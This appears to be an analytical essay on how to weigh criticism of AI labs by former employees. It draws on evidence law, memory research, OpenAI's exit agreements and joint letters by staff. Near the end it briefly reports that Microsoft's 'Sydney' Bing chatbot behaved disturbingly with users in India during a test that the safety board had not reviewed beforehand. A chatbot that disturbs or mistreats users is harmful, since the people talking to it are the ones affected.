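| Gretchen Krueger | Not by name | Yes | Yes | 2019–2024 |
| Girish Sastry | Not by name | Yes | Yes | 2019–2024 |
| Daniel Ziegler, Ramana Kumar, Neel Nanda | Yes | No | No | Ziegler, 2018–2021 |
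| Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Jeffrey Wu | Not by name | Yes | No | Between 2018 and 2024 |
| Page Hedley, Scott Aaronson, Ryan Lowe, Nisan Stiennon, Anish Tondwalkar | Not by name | No | Yes | Between 2017 and 2024 |
| Six anonymous signers | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Four still there in June 2024 |

Goldman counted nine former OpenAI employees on the April 2025 letter, but TechRepublic's *AI Experts Warn Against OpenAI's For-Profit Pivot* (2025) correctly counted ten. Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, is easy to miss because he signed at the top with the representatives of advocacy groups. With him, the three documents have thirty-five signatures instead of thirty-four, from between twenty and twenty-six people instead of between nineteen and twenty-five.

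The documents also depend on one another. A footnote in the letter cites the motion that Lessig filed for the twelve. Besides being the group's lawyer, Lessig publicly advocated for its cause. He signed the letter, and Encode (2025) named him among the more than 100 signers of another open letter, which the first letter's lead authors helped to organise in August 2025.

*Not for Private Gain* makes sharper accusations than the 2024 letter. It says that OpenAI rushed safety tests to meet a release schedule and broke a promise to give 20 per cent of its computing power to the team responsible for AGI safety. It evidently relies on published sources, since it footnotes each accusation and says that testing had "reportedly" become less thorough. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, who are not former OpenAI employees, also signed it. A signature therefore doesn't show that the signer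 witnessed the events, even if the signer once worked at OpenAI. Hedley had left by 2018 and Stiennon by 2020, well before OpenAI made the promise about computing power. A signer who had once told a reporter about rushed testing might also be the source of an article that the letter cites.

The brief raises a similar problem. NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort to transform into for-profit* quoted its claim that the twelve had collectively worked at OpenAI through its "formative years" and more recent development, but a judge could not learn from that claim which of them was present for a particular promise or meeting. The court was also not yet weighing evidence when Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief. As Eugene Volokh explained in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), it was considering only whether Musk had plausibly alleged something the law could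 remedy. Volokh, a law professor, was local counsel on the brief, so the twelve shared at least two lawyers.

Markov's separate declaration, in which he accused Altman of lying about the exit agreements, is easier to assess because it has one author. An employee who heard Altman can testify to what he said, but would need other evidence, such as a document, to know that it was false. According to Goldman, Markov also concluded that Altman was probably lying to employees about other important matters, but that is Markov's opinion.

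OpenAI also appears to have reused its own reply. It responded to the brief by saying that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, which was true of Markov. Twelve days later it used almost the same words about the letter, and the organisers responded that none of the former OpenAI staff who signed the letter worked at Anthropic.

### What a shared lawyer can do to an account

American lawyers are allowed to do a good deal to shape an honest witness's account. The American Bar Association's *The Ethics of Witness Preparation* (2023), also called Formal Opinion 508, permits them to tell a witness before he testifies what other people are expected to say, and to go over his own account with that in mind. It also permits them to refresh his memory with documents, suggest clearer words and advise him not to volunteer information.

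Lawyers may not help a witness testify falsely, pay him for the content of his evidence or tell him to play down how often they met. The association's ethics committee found no settled answer on how far a lawyer may script testimony that is otherwise true. It cited a 1993 case in which a trial judge disbarred two lawyers for pressing a witness hard over her choice of words. An appeal court held that the judge should not have disbarred them, because nothing suggested that the lawyers had acted in bad faith or that the witness's evidence was false.

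These rules protect the truth of testimony, but they do not require a lawyer to keep two clients' accounts independent. If Ada's lawyer tells Ben what Ada will say and helps him put his own memory into clear language, both may testify honestly and the lawyer has done nothing wrong. But Ben's account is now a weaker check on Ada's than it was before the meeting. In court, an opposing lawyer can ask Ben how he prepared, but readers of an open letter have no such opportunity.

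A lawyer can also make accounts more alike by removing details. Lessig's clients worried about liability, and he told Gazetteer SF that they were all trying to be careful. A careful lawyer would cut project names, dates and information about unreleased models, which a reader needs to tell one person's experience from another's. Two people who had seen quite different failures might then both say that products came before safety. If a lawyer has reviewed two accounts, a vague resemblance between them is therefore weak evidence that one speaker copied the other.

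Sharing a lawyer can also bring witnesses together. The twelve former employees behind the brief had to approve the same text, and some may have discussed it with each other. The lawyer's other clients may never have met.

No published draft, message or statement by a client suggests that Lessig told anyone what to say or passed one client's memories to another. This counts only slightly in his favour, because any evidence of coaching would probably stay hidden. Conversations between lawyers and clients are confidential, and he declined to tell Gazetteer SF what advice he was giving. Publicists, such as the firm that reportedly booked Jacob Coxon's interviews, can shape wording just as much, and no legal ethics committee supervises them.

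### How courts treat contact between witnesses

In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders claim they saw her commit adultery under a tree. Daniel questions them separately, and they name different kinds of tree. Under Rule 615 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, federal judges in the United States must likewise keep witnesses out of the courtroom while others testify, if either side asks. Since December 2023 the rule has also expressly allowed judges to forbid anyone from telling those witnesses what was said.

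Judges can enforce such orders severely. According to the American Bar Association, a government lawyer in the 2006 trial of Zacarias Moussaoui, a conspirator in the September 11 attacks, emailed transcripts to several future witnesses. The judge barred the government from introducing the affected evidence. But keeping witnesses apart cannot undo two years of conversations between former colleagues, who can also read each other's interviews.

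The High Court of Australia once had a strict rule for witnesses who had already been in contact. In *Hoch v The Queen* (1988), three boys, two of them brothers and the third their friend, accused a man who worked at their children's home of sexual offences. The judges held that the boys' accounts could not support one another if there was a reasonable possibility that they had invented the story together. Several similar accusations are persuasive because separate people are unlikely to make up the same thing, and the judges thought this reasoning failed once joint invention was a realistic possibility.

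The judges in *Hoch* were right that the chance of a shared falsehood matters most, but their rule treated a matter of degree as all or nothing. Even with a 30 per cent chance of a common source, the evidence of five witnesses can have almost double the likelihood ratio of one witness's evidence. Under *Hoch*, a judge who thought that 30 per cent was a reasonable possibility would have discarded everything the other four added. Queensland, where the case began, changed the law in 1997 to leave possible collusion to the jury. New South Wales did so in 2020, after a royal commission into child sexual abuse.

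The House of Lords had rejected the strict approach in *R v H* (1995), in which a man's adopted daughter and stepdaughter both accused him of abuse. It held that a judge deciding whether to admit such evidence should normally assume that it is true. The jury then hears the evidence, and the judge warns them not to treat one account as support for the other unless they are satisfied that the witnesses did not collude. The judge should still intervene if no reasonable jury could find the accounts free from collusion.

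The Criminal Justice Act 2003 later gave English judges a wide definition of contamination. It covers evidence that is false, misleading or merely different from what it would have been because the witness knew of another person's allegation. When such contamination affects evidence of a defendant's bad character, the judge must stop the case only if it is serious enough to make a conviction unsafe. A critic's account that changed because of Kokotajlo's interviews would be contaminated by that definition, even if it were still mostly the critic's own.

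Scotland has the most useful precedent for former employees. Its law does not allow a criminal conviction on one witness's word alone. It requires corroboration, meaning support from a source that does not depend on that witness. In 1930 the appeal judges considered the case of Samuel Moorov, a Glasgow draper whose female employees accused him of assaulting them. For many of the incidents, the woman herself was the only witness. The judges held that women who described separate incidents could corroborate one another if the acts were so close in time, character and circumstances that they formed a single course of conduct. If there is a realistic suggestion of collusion, the jury must decide whether the witnesses are independent.

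Moorov's accusers shared an employer and could easily have talked to each other, but their evidence was still valuable because each described something that had happened to her. The same is true of former OpenAI staff when each describes the exit papers he or she received from the company. The Moorov rule is much less useful when twelve people endorse a general statement that the company abandoned its mission, because nobody can compare the incidents behind it.

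Most of these systems now let whoever weighs the evidence decide how much contact between witnesses matters, for good reasons. Victims of the same person often belong to one family or workplace, so a rule that excluded everyone who had talked would discard many true accusations. Whether two people colluded is also a question of their honesty, which is for juries to decide, and a judge who ruled on it first would have to try much of the case twice. Contact may also have affected only one detail of an account. The argument for exclusion is that jurors may not discount such accounts enough, which can send an innocent person to prison. A historian or legislator doesn't run that risk, and can record the contact beside the account and give the account less weight.

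### Statements made before the motive

The US Supreme Court considered a different way of testing a witness in *Tome v. United States* (1995). Prosecutors accused Matthew Tome of abusing his four-year-old daughter while she lived with him. The defence argued that the girl made the allegation because she wanted to stay with her mother. In reply, the prosecution called six people to repeat seven statements in which she had described the abuse.

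The justices held, by five votes to four, that the prosecution could not use the statements to rebut that charge, because she had made them all after the alleged motive arose. Repetition alone does little to answer the charge, but a consistent statement from before the motive existed is much stronger evidence. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought timing should affect a statement's weight but should not be a fixed bar to using it. He pointed out that people sometimes speak spontaneously, when the alleged motive is unlikely to have influenced them. His approach suits historians better, though the majority was right to focus on when the alleged motive arose.

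That date depends on the motive the reader suspects. A reader who thinks Lessig shaped Kokotajlo's complaint can look for statements from before the second half of May 2024, such as the email Kokotajlo sent his team that April. But if the suspected motive is loyalty to a movement he knew before he joined OpenAI, nothing he wrote as an employee is early enough, and his consistency since April 2024 does not resolve that suspicion.

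In a comment of 11 May, which AIWI quotes, he wrote that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI but was not sure yet what he would want to say. Less than four weeks later, he called the company reckless in the New York Times. He may have held that opinion all along and hesitated to publish it, since he also wrote that he was scared of media attention. He may also have sharpened it in conversation with the people who were contacting him. Notes or messages from before May could show which accusations he had already made in private.

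Markov's job at Anthropic is the motive to examine. If he had written to a friend in May 2024 that Altman was lying about the exit agreements, before Anthropic approached him, that message would be stronger evidence on this point than his later declaration. It would show that his belief did not come from his new employer, though it would not prove that Altman lied.

### What memory experiments found

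Psychologists have measured how readily witnesses adopt each other's memories. For *Memory conformity* (2003), Gabbert, Memon and Allan showed 60 students and 60 older adults a short film of a young woman entering an empty office to return a book. The members of each pair believed they had watched the same film, but they had seen it from different angles. Each angle showed details that the other didn't, and only one showed her taking money from a wallet.

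Some pairs discussed the film before each person took a memory test alone. Of the people who had talked, 71 per cent recalled at least one detail they could not have seen, while nobody in the other pairs did. After a discussion, 60 per cent of the people whose film did not show the theft said the woman was guilty. The older participants were no more susceptible than the students.

Those people were right that she had taken the money, but they were mistaken about how they knew. A reader who checked only the accuracy of their statements would find nothing wrong, but anyone who counted them as eyewitnesses to the theft would count twice as many observations as there were.

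Later researchers have repeated the basic finding many times. Ito and colleagues (2019) tested 486 people in ten countries. The two people in each pair sat side by side and watched versions of a film that differed in some details. They then answered questions together before taking a test alone. In all ten countries, participants often gave their partner's answer in place of what they had seen, especially if they had not disputed it during the discussion. A record of an argument between two witnesses is therefore a reason to trust both more.

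Hope, Ost and colleagues (2008) compared pairs of strangers, friends and romantic partners, and found that people who already knew each other were more likely than strangers to adopt details from each other. Paterson and Kemp (2006) surveyed Australian students and found that 86 per cent of those who had witnessed a serious event with other people had discussed it with them. Such discussion is normal, so contact between former colleagues is not a sign of a plot.

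None of these percentages carries over directly to the labs. The participants saw a film once, had no stake in it and answered questions about small details soon afterwards. An employee who spent three years on a safety team has far more to remember, and is unlikely to borrow a friend's memory of whether she received a non-disparagement agreement. She may also have emails to check. In other ways she is more open to influence than the volunteers, because she has had years of conversations with friends who left for similar reasons, and much of her testimony consists of judgements. Talking with others can more easily change her judgement that a manager "ignored" a warning than a volunteer's memory of whether a woman took a wallet, and the experiments did not test changes in judgement.

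Even modest borrowing makes a second report weaker evidence. Suppose Ben would adopt Ada's story of the skipped safety test three times in ten after talking to her, and would otherwise rely on his own knowledge. Once Ada has reported it, he would report it with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 if the test was skipped and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 if it was not. His agreement multiplies the odds that the test was skipped by about 2, while an independent report would have multiplied them by 4. If he had written his account before they spoke, it would keep its full value.

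### Checks on a joint statement

Drafts are the best place to start, because a shared document usually records who wrote and changed each sentence. If one organiser wrote everything and twelve people added their names within an hour, the text is close to one person's account. If a signer had a sentence removed because she knew it was false, or added an incident of her own, she was checking the text against what she knew. People who read a draft and refused to sign are also worth finding, because they can identify the sentence they would not accept.

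Reporters should then ask each signer when he first discussed the subject with each organiser, the lawyer and each of the other signers. Hilton, who left OpenAI in 2023, may have formed his opinion long before he heard of Lessig, but someone who first read about the exit agreements in Vox could not have.

Those dates make older private statements useful. Emails to managers, messages to friends, exit interview notes and complaints to OpenAI's anonymous hotline, which opened in April 2024, might contain an account from before the contact. OpenAI holds some of these records and could publish them if they contradicted its critics. Writing an account early may also protect the writer's memory. Gabbert, Hope and colleagues (2012) found that mock witnesses who completed a detailed written account soon after an event were less susceptible to misleading information later.

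Separate interviews are still worthwhile after a letter has appeared, but the interviewer should begin by asking each person to describe one incident from start to finish, not by reading the letter out. The interviewer can then use Daniel's method and ask about something no organiser or lawyer would have thought to discuss, such as who was late to the meeting or what the team did that afternoon. Some disagreement over such details is a good sign. The same checks would suit the November 2023 letter in which OpenAI's staff demanded Sam Altman's return.

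## Accounting for those who stay silent

The number of former employees who criticise a lab means little unless readers also know how many people left and could have spoken. Suppose that 1,000 people leave a company, and that 1 per cent of staff in this field would publicly criticise any employer because of a bad manager or a missed promotion. The company would then have about ten public critics even if it handled safety well, and a journalist who interviewed all ten could still write an alarming article about it.

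### How many critics to expect

Ten critics can even be evidence that a company is careful. Suppose that 1 per cent of the people who leave a careful company criticise it, compared with 3 per cent at a careless one, and that each person decides independently. If 1,000 people have left, a careful company should have about ten critics and a careless one about thirty, so exactly ten would be about 10,000 times more probable if the company were careful. The result changes if some of the people who left cannot speak.

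| Leavers free to speak | Critics expected if the company is careful | Critics expected if it is careless | Likelihood ratio of exactly ten critics, for carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 0.0001 |
| 667 | 6.7 | 20 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 5 | 15 | 2.7 |
| 333 | 3.3 | 10 | 81 |

If contracts silence two-thirds of the leavers, the ten critics who had seemed to be evidence in the company's favour become strong evidence against it. These rates are invented, and real leavers encourage one another to speak, so real likelihood ratios should be much closer to 1. But other leavers' silence counts in a company's favour only to the extent that they were free to speak.

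The usual estimate that more than 500 people have left OpenAI comes from *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post with an incomplete list compiled in mid-2024. Eighteen former OpenAI employees signed at least one of the three joint documents of 2024 and 2025. That is at most 3.6 per cent of the leavers, which makes OpenAI look more like the careless company in the example than the careful one. But the organisers looked for signers, and signing a letter takes less resolve than calling a reporter.

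Five hundred is also the wrong denominator for a claim that only safety staff could check. Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that about 16 people remained of the some 30 who had worked on the safety of very powerful AI. Besides the team's two leaders, her article names eight people who had left. Two of them, Jeffrey Wu and Todor Markov, signed the court brief the following April. Two in eight is a much higher rate than 18 in 500, but eight is a small sample, and labs tend to hire people prone to worry for safety jobs. Kokotajlo suspected that the others shared his reasons for leaving, but he could not speak for all of them.

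### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements since at least 2017. From 2019 it also threatened to take away their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which often made up most of their pay.

The terms were unusually harsh. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) reported that signers could never criticise the company or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who broke it was liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur. According to the LessWrong list, another clause forbade any action that might harm OpenAI's business, but Jacob Hilton replied that it was meant only to stop people from taking OpenAI's business relationships.

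Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, which put about $1.7 million of his shares at risk. Piper reported on the agreements in Vox on 17 May. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision allowing it should never have existed, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

On 22 May Vox published the documents. One was a termination letter that gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release "in order to retain" their shares. Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, had signed that letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handled staff equity. Those papers allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero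 and to decide who could take part in share sales.

At least two departing employees had only seven days to accept OpenAI's terms, and the company resisted requests for more time. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his shares but told him he could not join future tender offers, when staff of a private company can sell their shares. Such offers may be years apart. So OpenAI could have kept its promise never to cancel anyone's equity and still left him unable to sell his shares.

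Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the clauses, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers draft. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge, and the company did not answer directly. Kwon told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier.

When OpenAI removed the clause, it also said it would release former staff unless the promise not to criticise was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as releasing "a majority" of past employees. By 31 July the company was telling senators that it had voided the provisions for everyone, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2024).

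It is unclear whether Kokotajlo lost any equity. Piper wrote that he had to surrender it, but OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's vested shares, whether or not they had signed. Either way, he expected to lose his shares when he refused to sign.

William Saunders's case shows that silence in those months was weak evidence that a leaver had no complaints. He resigned in February 2024 and, when asked why, answered "no comment". In June, after the release, he told the New York Times that he had not joined OpenAI to "put things out into the world and see what happens", as quoted in the NZ Herald. By then he also had a lawyer and a group of colleagues to speak with, so the release may not fully explain why he spoke.

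By the spring after the agreements were removed, only eighteen former employees had signed a joint document under their own names. If the agreements had been the main reason hundreds of angry people kept quiet, far more criticism should have followed. Either most people who left had no serious complaint or something else was keeping them quiet.

### Restraints that remain

Several reasons to stay silent remained after May 2024. A former employee who now works at METR wrote, in a comment on the LessWrong list, that fear of losing money had never affected any decision. The commenter thought confidentiality agreements mattered more, because they cover anything a person observed inside the company. Labs can also punish critics informally, by losing interest in joint research or making life harder for the critics' friends on the staff. And many researchers would rather look like neutral experts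 than campaigners.

Another commenter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email lifting the ban on criticism but thought the ban on mentioning the agreement still applied. The commenter said nothing in public until OpenAI gave permission. When the list first appeared, only five people had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them, and some of the others may have been waiting because they also thought they couldn't mention the agreement.

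Like OpenAI, Anthropic had included non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements. It acknowledged this in July 2024 and said it would not enforce the clauses against people with safety concerns.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They said the company's agreements had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards that Congress offers to people who report violations. OpenAI replied that its handbook now allowed staff to report to any government agency. Senator Warren's office then asked which document would prevail if the handbook and an employee's contract conflicted, which anyone thinking of speaking out would want to know first.

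California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or to retaliate against those who do. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it probably would not have covered Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can act on them, but not interviews with journalists.

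SB 53 may therefore lead to more complaints without producing more public critics. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must report each year on the complaints received, with names removed. These reports will not depend on who enjoys publicity or has a good lawyer, but they will still leave out anyone who is afraid to complain.

### The staff who wanted Altman back

Before May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements restricted criticism but not praise, so former employees could share favourable opinions publicly much more easily than hostile ones. When Ilya Sutskever resigned that month, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Six months earlier, he had sent the directors 52 pages of accusations against Altman. He may have believed both statements, but nobody could have guessed the accusations from his farewell.

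The largest show of support for Altman was a November 2023 letter in which OpenAI staff threatened to join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported about 500 signatures at first and more than 700 by Monday afternoon. By the end of that day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

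That is 97 per cent of the company, whereas a few per cent of leavers have signed anything critical. But the employees had a strong reason to sign regardless of what they thought of Altman. The company's collapse could have wiped out their equity, and they were expecting a chance to sell some of it. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes one who thought Altman "not the best CEO" but pointed to the millions of dollars at stake. A former employee still in touch with the staff called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff". Wccftech adds that some people felt pressure to sign. Both articles repeat one Business Insider report based on unnamed people's accounts, so they count as a single source and cannot show how common the pressure was.

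Suppose that 97 per cent of staff would sign if Altman were honest with them, and that 90 per cent would sign to save their shares if he were not. Each signature then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.08 in favour of his honesty. The ratios for the 747 signatures cannot be multiplied together because the signatures were not independent. Roughly 240 people signed after about 500 colleagues had, and the rest worked in the same offices and talked all weekend. A refusal would be stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 3.3 against his honesty, but some of the 23 people who did not sign may have been on holiday rather than refusing.

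Two of Altman's public supporters that weekend had supplied much of the case against him. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter. Mira Murati, the source of most of Sutskever's screenshots, posted that "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Someone could evidently think that Altman misled his colleagues and still want the company to survive, with him in charge if necessary. The letter is therefore good evidence that staff opposed the board's decision, but almost worthless as evidence about whether Altman was honest or OpenAI was careful.

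### Praise from inside

Current employees who praise their company own shares in it, have managers who decide their promotions, and may have company lawyers reading what they write. Simo, a senior executive who had joined OpenAI four months earlier, wrote in *Joining OpenAI at 10* that the company had stayed deeply "anchored to its focus on research, safety" and its mission. An executive would write much the same whether or not the company was careful, and she had not been there during the years most critics describe.

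Departures also change the average opinion among staff, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 15 members of a 30-person safety team are worried about their company, and 14 people leave, 12 of them worried. Only 3 of the remaining 16 are worried, so the proportion has dropped from 50 to 19 per cent. A poll of current staff would make the company look much improved, even though it hasn't changed.

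Former employees who speak well of a lab are more useful, because they no longer have a manager to please. Calvin French-Owen was an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025 and helped build its coding assistant, Codex. *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025) reported that there was no drama behind his exit. Three weeks after leaving, he published a long account of the company because he had seen "not a lot of first-hand accounts" of its culture (quoted in Hasnain, *Reflections on OpenAI*).

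French-Owen wrote that more people at OpenAI worked on safety than one would guess from reading its critics online. These employees worked mostly on practical dangers such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and less on the possibility that AI systems might seek power. He also thought OpenAI should publish more of this work. By the time he left, the standard paperwork no longer forbade criticism, so his praise deserves more weight than praise in a farewell message from 2023.

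French-Owen's account contradicts the critics less than it first seems to. Jan Leike and Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI neglected the risks of much more powerful future systems, and French-Owen also thought that work on those risks was not the focus. He arrived in the month that Leike and Sutskever left. *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) reports that the staff grew from 1,000 to 3,000 during French-Owen's time there, and that after little more than a year he had been there longer than about 70 per cent of his colleagues. Most of the employees who could describe OpenAI in 2025 had therefore not worked there when the 2024 critics did.

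His account is also valuable because no grievance or campaign explains why he wrote it. People who leave for ordinary reasons seldom write about it, and newspapers seldom interview them, so his account may represent many that nobody has heard. But he may instead be unusually content, and one volunteer's account is not enough to tell which is true.

### The July 2026 letter

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter that lab employees published on 28 July 2026, is the largest joint statement from people inside the labs. A copy of the list from that day (akrolsmir, 2026, in *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signers: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison wrote about the letter a few days later.

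The signers wanted tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Even those who signed disagreed about what they wanted. The Decoder read the comments on the letter's website and found that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, hoped the labs would design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in.

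Dario Amodei signed the letter, and so did Jacob Coxon, who resigned six weeks later and accused Amodei's company of acting irresponsibly. Signers could disagree about the labs' conduct, but the letter shows that concern about the speed of AI research extends far beyond a few former employees, to people who still hold shares and senior jobs. That makes it harder to attribute the critics' fears to resentment of a former employer.

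Signing was also much safer than in 2024, when all four current OpenAI employees who joined the "Right to Warn" letter withheld their names. This time OpenAI endorsed the text. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. Some may have wanted to avoid online abuse, and others may have doubted that their managers' tolerance would last.

thezvi reprinted Andrew Trask's estimate that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's, using staff numbers from LinkedIn. It would be a mistake to conclude that 90 per cent of Anthropic's employees disagreed. The letter had been public for less than a day, and many of the others may never have considered signing. Nor do the percentages show that Anthropic's staff worry three times as much as OpenAI's, because Anthropic's chief executive had signed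 and worried people may prefer to work there.

### What a fair sample would need

To learn what former employees think, a researcher would start with a list of everyone who had left, including the sales staff and the people who moved to another city. The companies have such lists, and outsiders could assemble rough ones from LinkedIn. The interviewer should have no tie to a lab, a campaign group or a lawyer for either side. The interviewer should ask everyone the same specific questions, such as whether they saw anyone shorten a safety test, before asking whether the company was careless.

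Survey respondents would need confidentiality, but hiding their names would not be enough, because a former employee who describes an internal test to a researcher may still be breaking a contract with the lab. The lab would have to waive that contract in writing for the survey, and a refusal would be worth reporting.

The response rate limits what the answers can show. Suppose 300 of 500 leavers reply and 90 of them, or 30 per cent, say the company was careless. The other 200 might all agree or all disagree, so the true figure could be anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. If 450 replied and 30 per cent of them said the same, the range would narrow to between 27 and 37 per cent. The joint documents, with eighteen named signers from the same 500 people, leave a range from 3.6 per cent to nearly 100.

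Nobody seems to have published a survey of former lab employees that meets these conditions. The LessWrong list had names but no interviewer, and it depended on volunteers willing to reply in public. AI Impacts used a closer method in its 2022 survey. It wrote to about 4,270 researchers who had published at two leading conferences and received 738 replies, a rate of 17 per cent. But it asked them about the future of AI, not about how their employers behaved.

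Some claims that now rest on insiders' word would be easy to check this way. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan. A confidential survey that recorded seniority could confirm or refute that within weeks. People who have left other technology companies should be asked the same questions, because otherwise nobody can say whether 1 per cent or 5 per cent of leavers would criticise any employer.

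## Finding confirmation outside the group

Nobody has properly surveyed former lab employees, so the best check on the critics is evidence from other sources. The English Court of Criminal Appeal settled what such evidence has to show in *R v Baskerville* (1916), when it upheld Baskerville's conviction for gross indecency with two boys. The law distrusted the boys' evidence because it treated them as his accomplices, but the prosecution also had a letter in Baskerville's handwriting, in which he sent money and arranged a meeting.

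Lord Reading, the Lord Chief Justice, held that corroboration must be independent of the witness and must connect the accused with the crime, not just show that a crime took place. Suppose Ada says that her manager cancelled a safety test. An email in which the manager told the testers to stop would corroborate her. A calendar entry for the test would not, because it would show only that somebody had planned one. Ada's diary would not either, however early she wrote it, because she is the source of both the diary and the testimony.

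### Why admissions carry so much weight

Baskerville's letter was powerful partly because he wrote it himself. American courts exclude most second-hand statements, but Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a jury hear what an opposing party said outside court. A party has little reason to object that it couldn't cross-examine itself, and people rarely make false admissions that damage them.

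Companies deny accusations so routinely that a denial is weak evidence. Suppose a company accused of skipping a test admits it 3 times in 10 when the accusation is true and once in 1,000 when it is false, and otherwise denies it. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 300, and a denial has a ratio of about 0.7. A reader who was 31 per cent confident in the accusation after hearing Ada would drop to 24 per cent after a denial and rise to more than 99 per cent after an admission.

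Admissions are often narrow, though. Altman admitted that OpenAI's exit papers had contained a clause that should never have existed, but he denied having known about it. His statement is excellent evidence that the clause existed, but it is almost no help in establishing who approved it.

The table ranks kinds of confirmation by how little they usually depend on the critics, starting with the least dependent.

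| Confirmation | How the critics could still have shaped it | Other common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Records made at the time | A critic wrote them or chose which ones to release | They may not mention the disputed point |
| Admissions by the company | The company accepted a press report without checking it | They tend to concede as little as possible |
| Sworn testimony under cross-examination | The witness learned the story from a critic | Each side's lawyers choose which witnesses to call |
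| Critics with other concerns and other ties | They had read the earlier critics | They usually support a different claim |
| Colleagues from the same circle | They share friends, beliefs and sources | They may have the same reasons to exaggerate |

The order is only a starting point, because an account from a friend of the critic who sat in a meeting is better evidence of what happened there than a calendar entry.

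### Microsoft's test in India

Nearly every kind of evidence in the table has since emerged on Kokotajlo's claim about Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of Bing in India, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft ran the test without approval from the deployment safety board it shared with OpenAI. He also said the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

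The NZ Herald text includes a denial from Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw, who said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He also said a predecessor of the safety board had approved Microsoft's first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023.

Some records predate the dispute. Fortune (2023) reported that people in India had encountered the chatbot's disturbing behavior months before an American columnist made it famous. One user's exchange with "Sydney", as the chatbot called itself, dates from November 2022. Nobody in Kokotajlo's group created that record. It confirms that Microsoft was running a chatbot in India and that the chatbot misbehaved, but a user could not see which model was answering or whether a board had approved it.

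Microsoft's statement to Semafor in early 2023 is no clearer. The company said it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. That fits Shaw's later denial, but it also fits Kokotajlo's claim, because Microsoft could have changed the model over the next two years.

Microsoft eventually withdrew the denial. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reported that the company confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India after The New Yorker published an investigation in April 2026. Later versions of the New York Times report appear to date the reversal to June 2024 and to include a fuller concession. In that account, Shaw said that Bing had run a small test with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed it beforehand but approved it later.

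Microsoft's admission shows that Kokotajlo's source was right about the model, and that Kokotajlo passed the story on accurately and was open about having heard it from someone else. Those are reasons to take his next second-hand report a little more seriously. He is still not an eyewitness, and a reader who wants to know which model Microsoft used can now rely on Microsoft instead. The episode should also make readers more careful with corporate denials. A spokesman seldom has first-hand knowledge of an engineering test, so Shaw's denial was probably second-hand too.

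Microsoft's account of its safety practices shows why approval mattered. Microsoft said that it and OpenAI had set up the board's procedures in 2021 to review models before their first release or later deployment, and had used the procedures on several models, including GPT-4. All of that could be true even if the Indian test came before the review.

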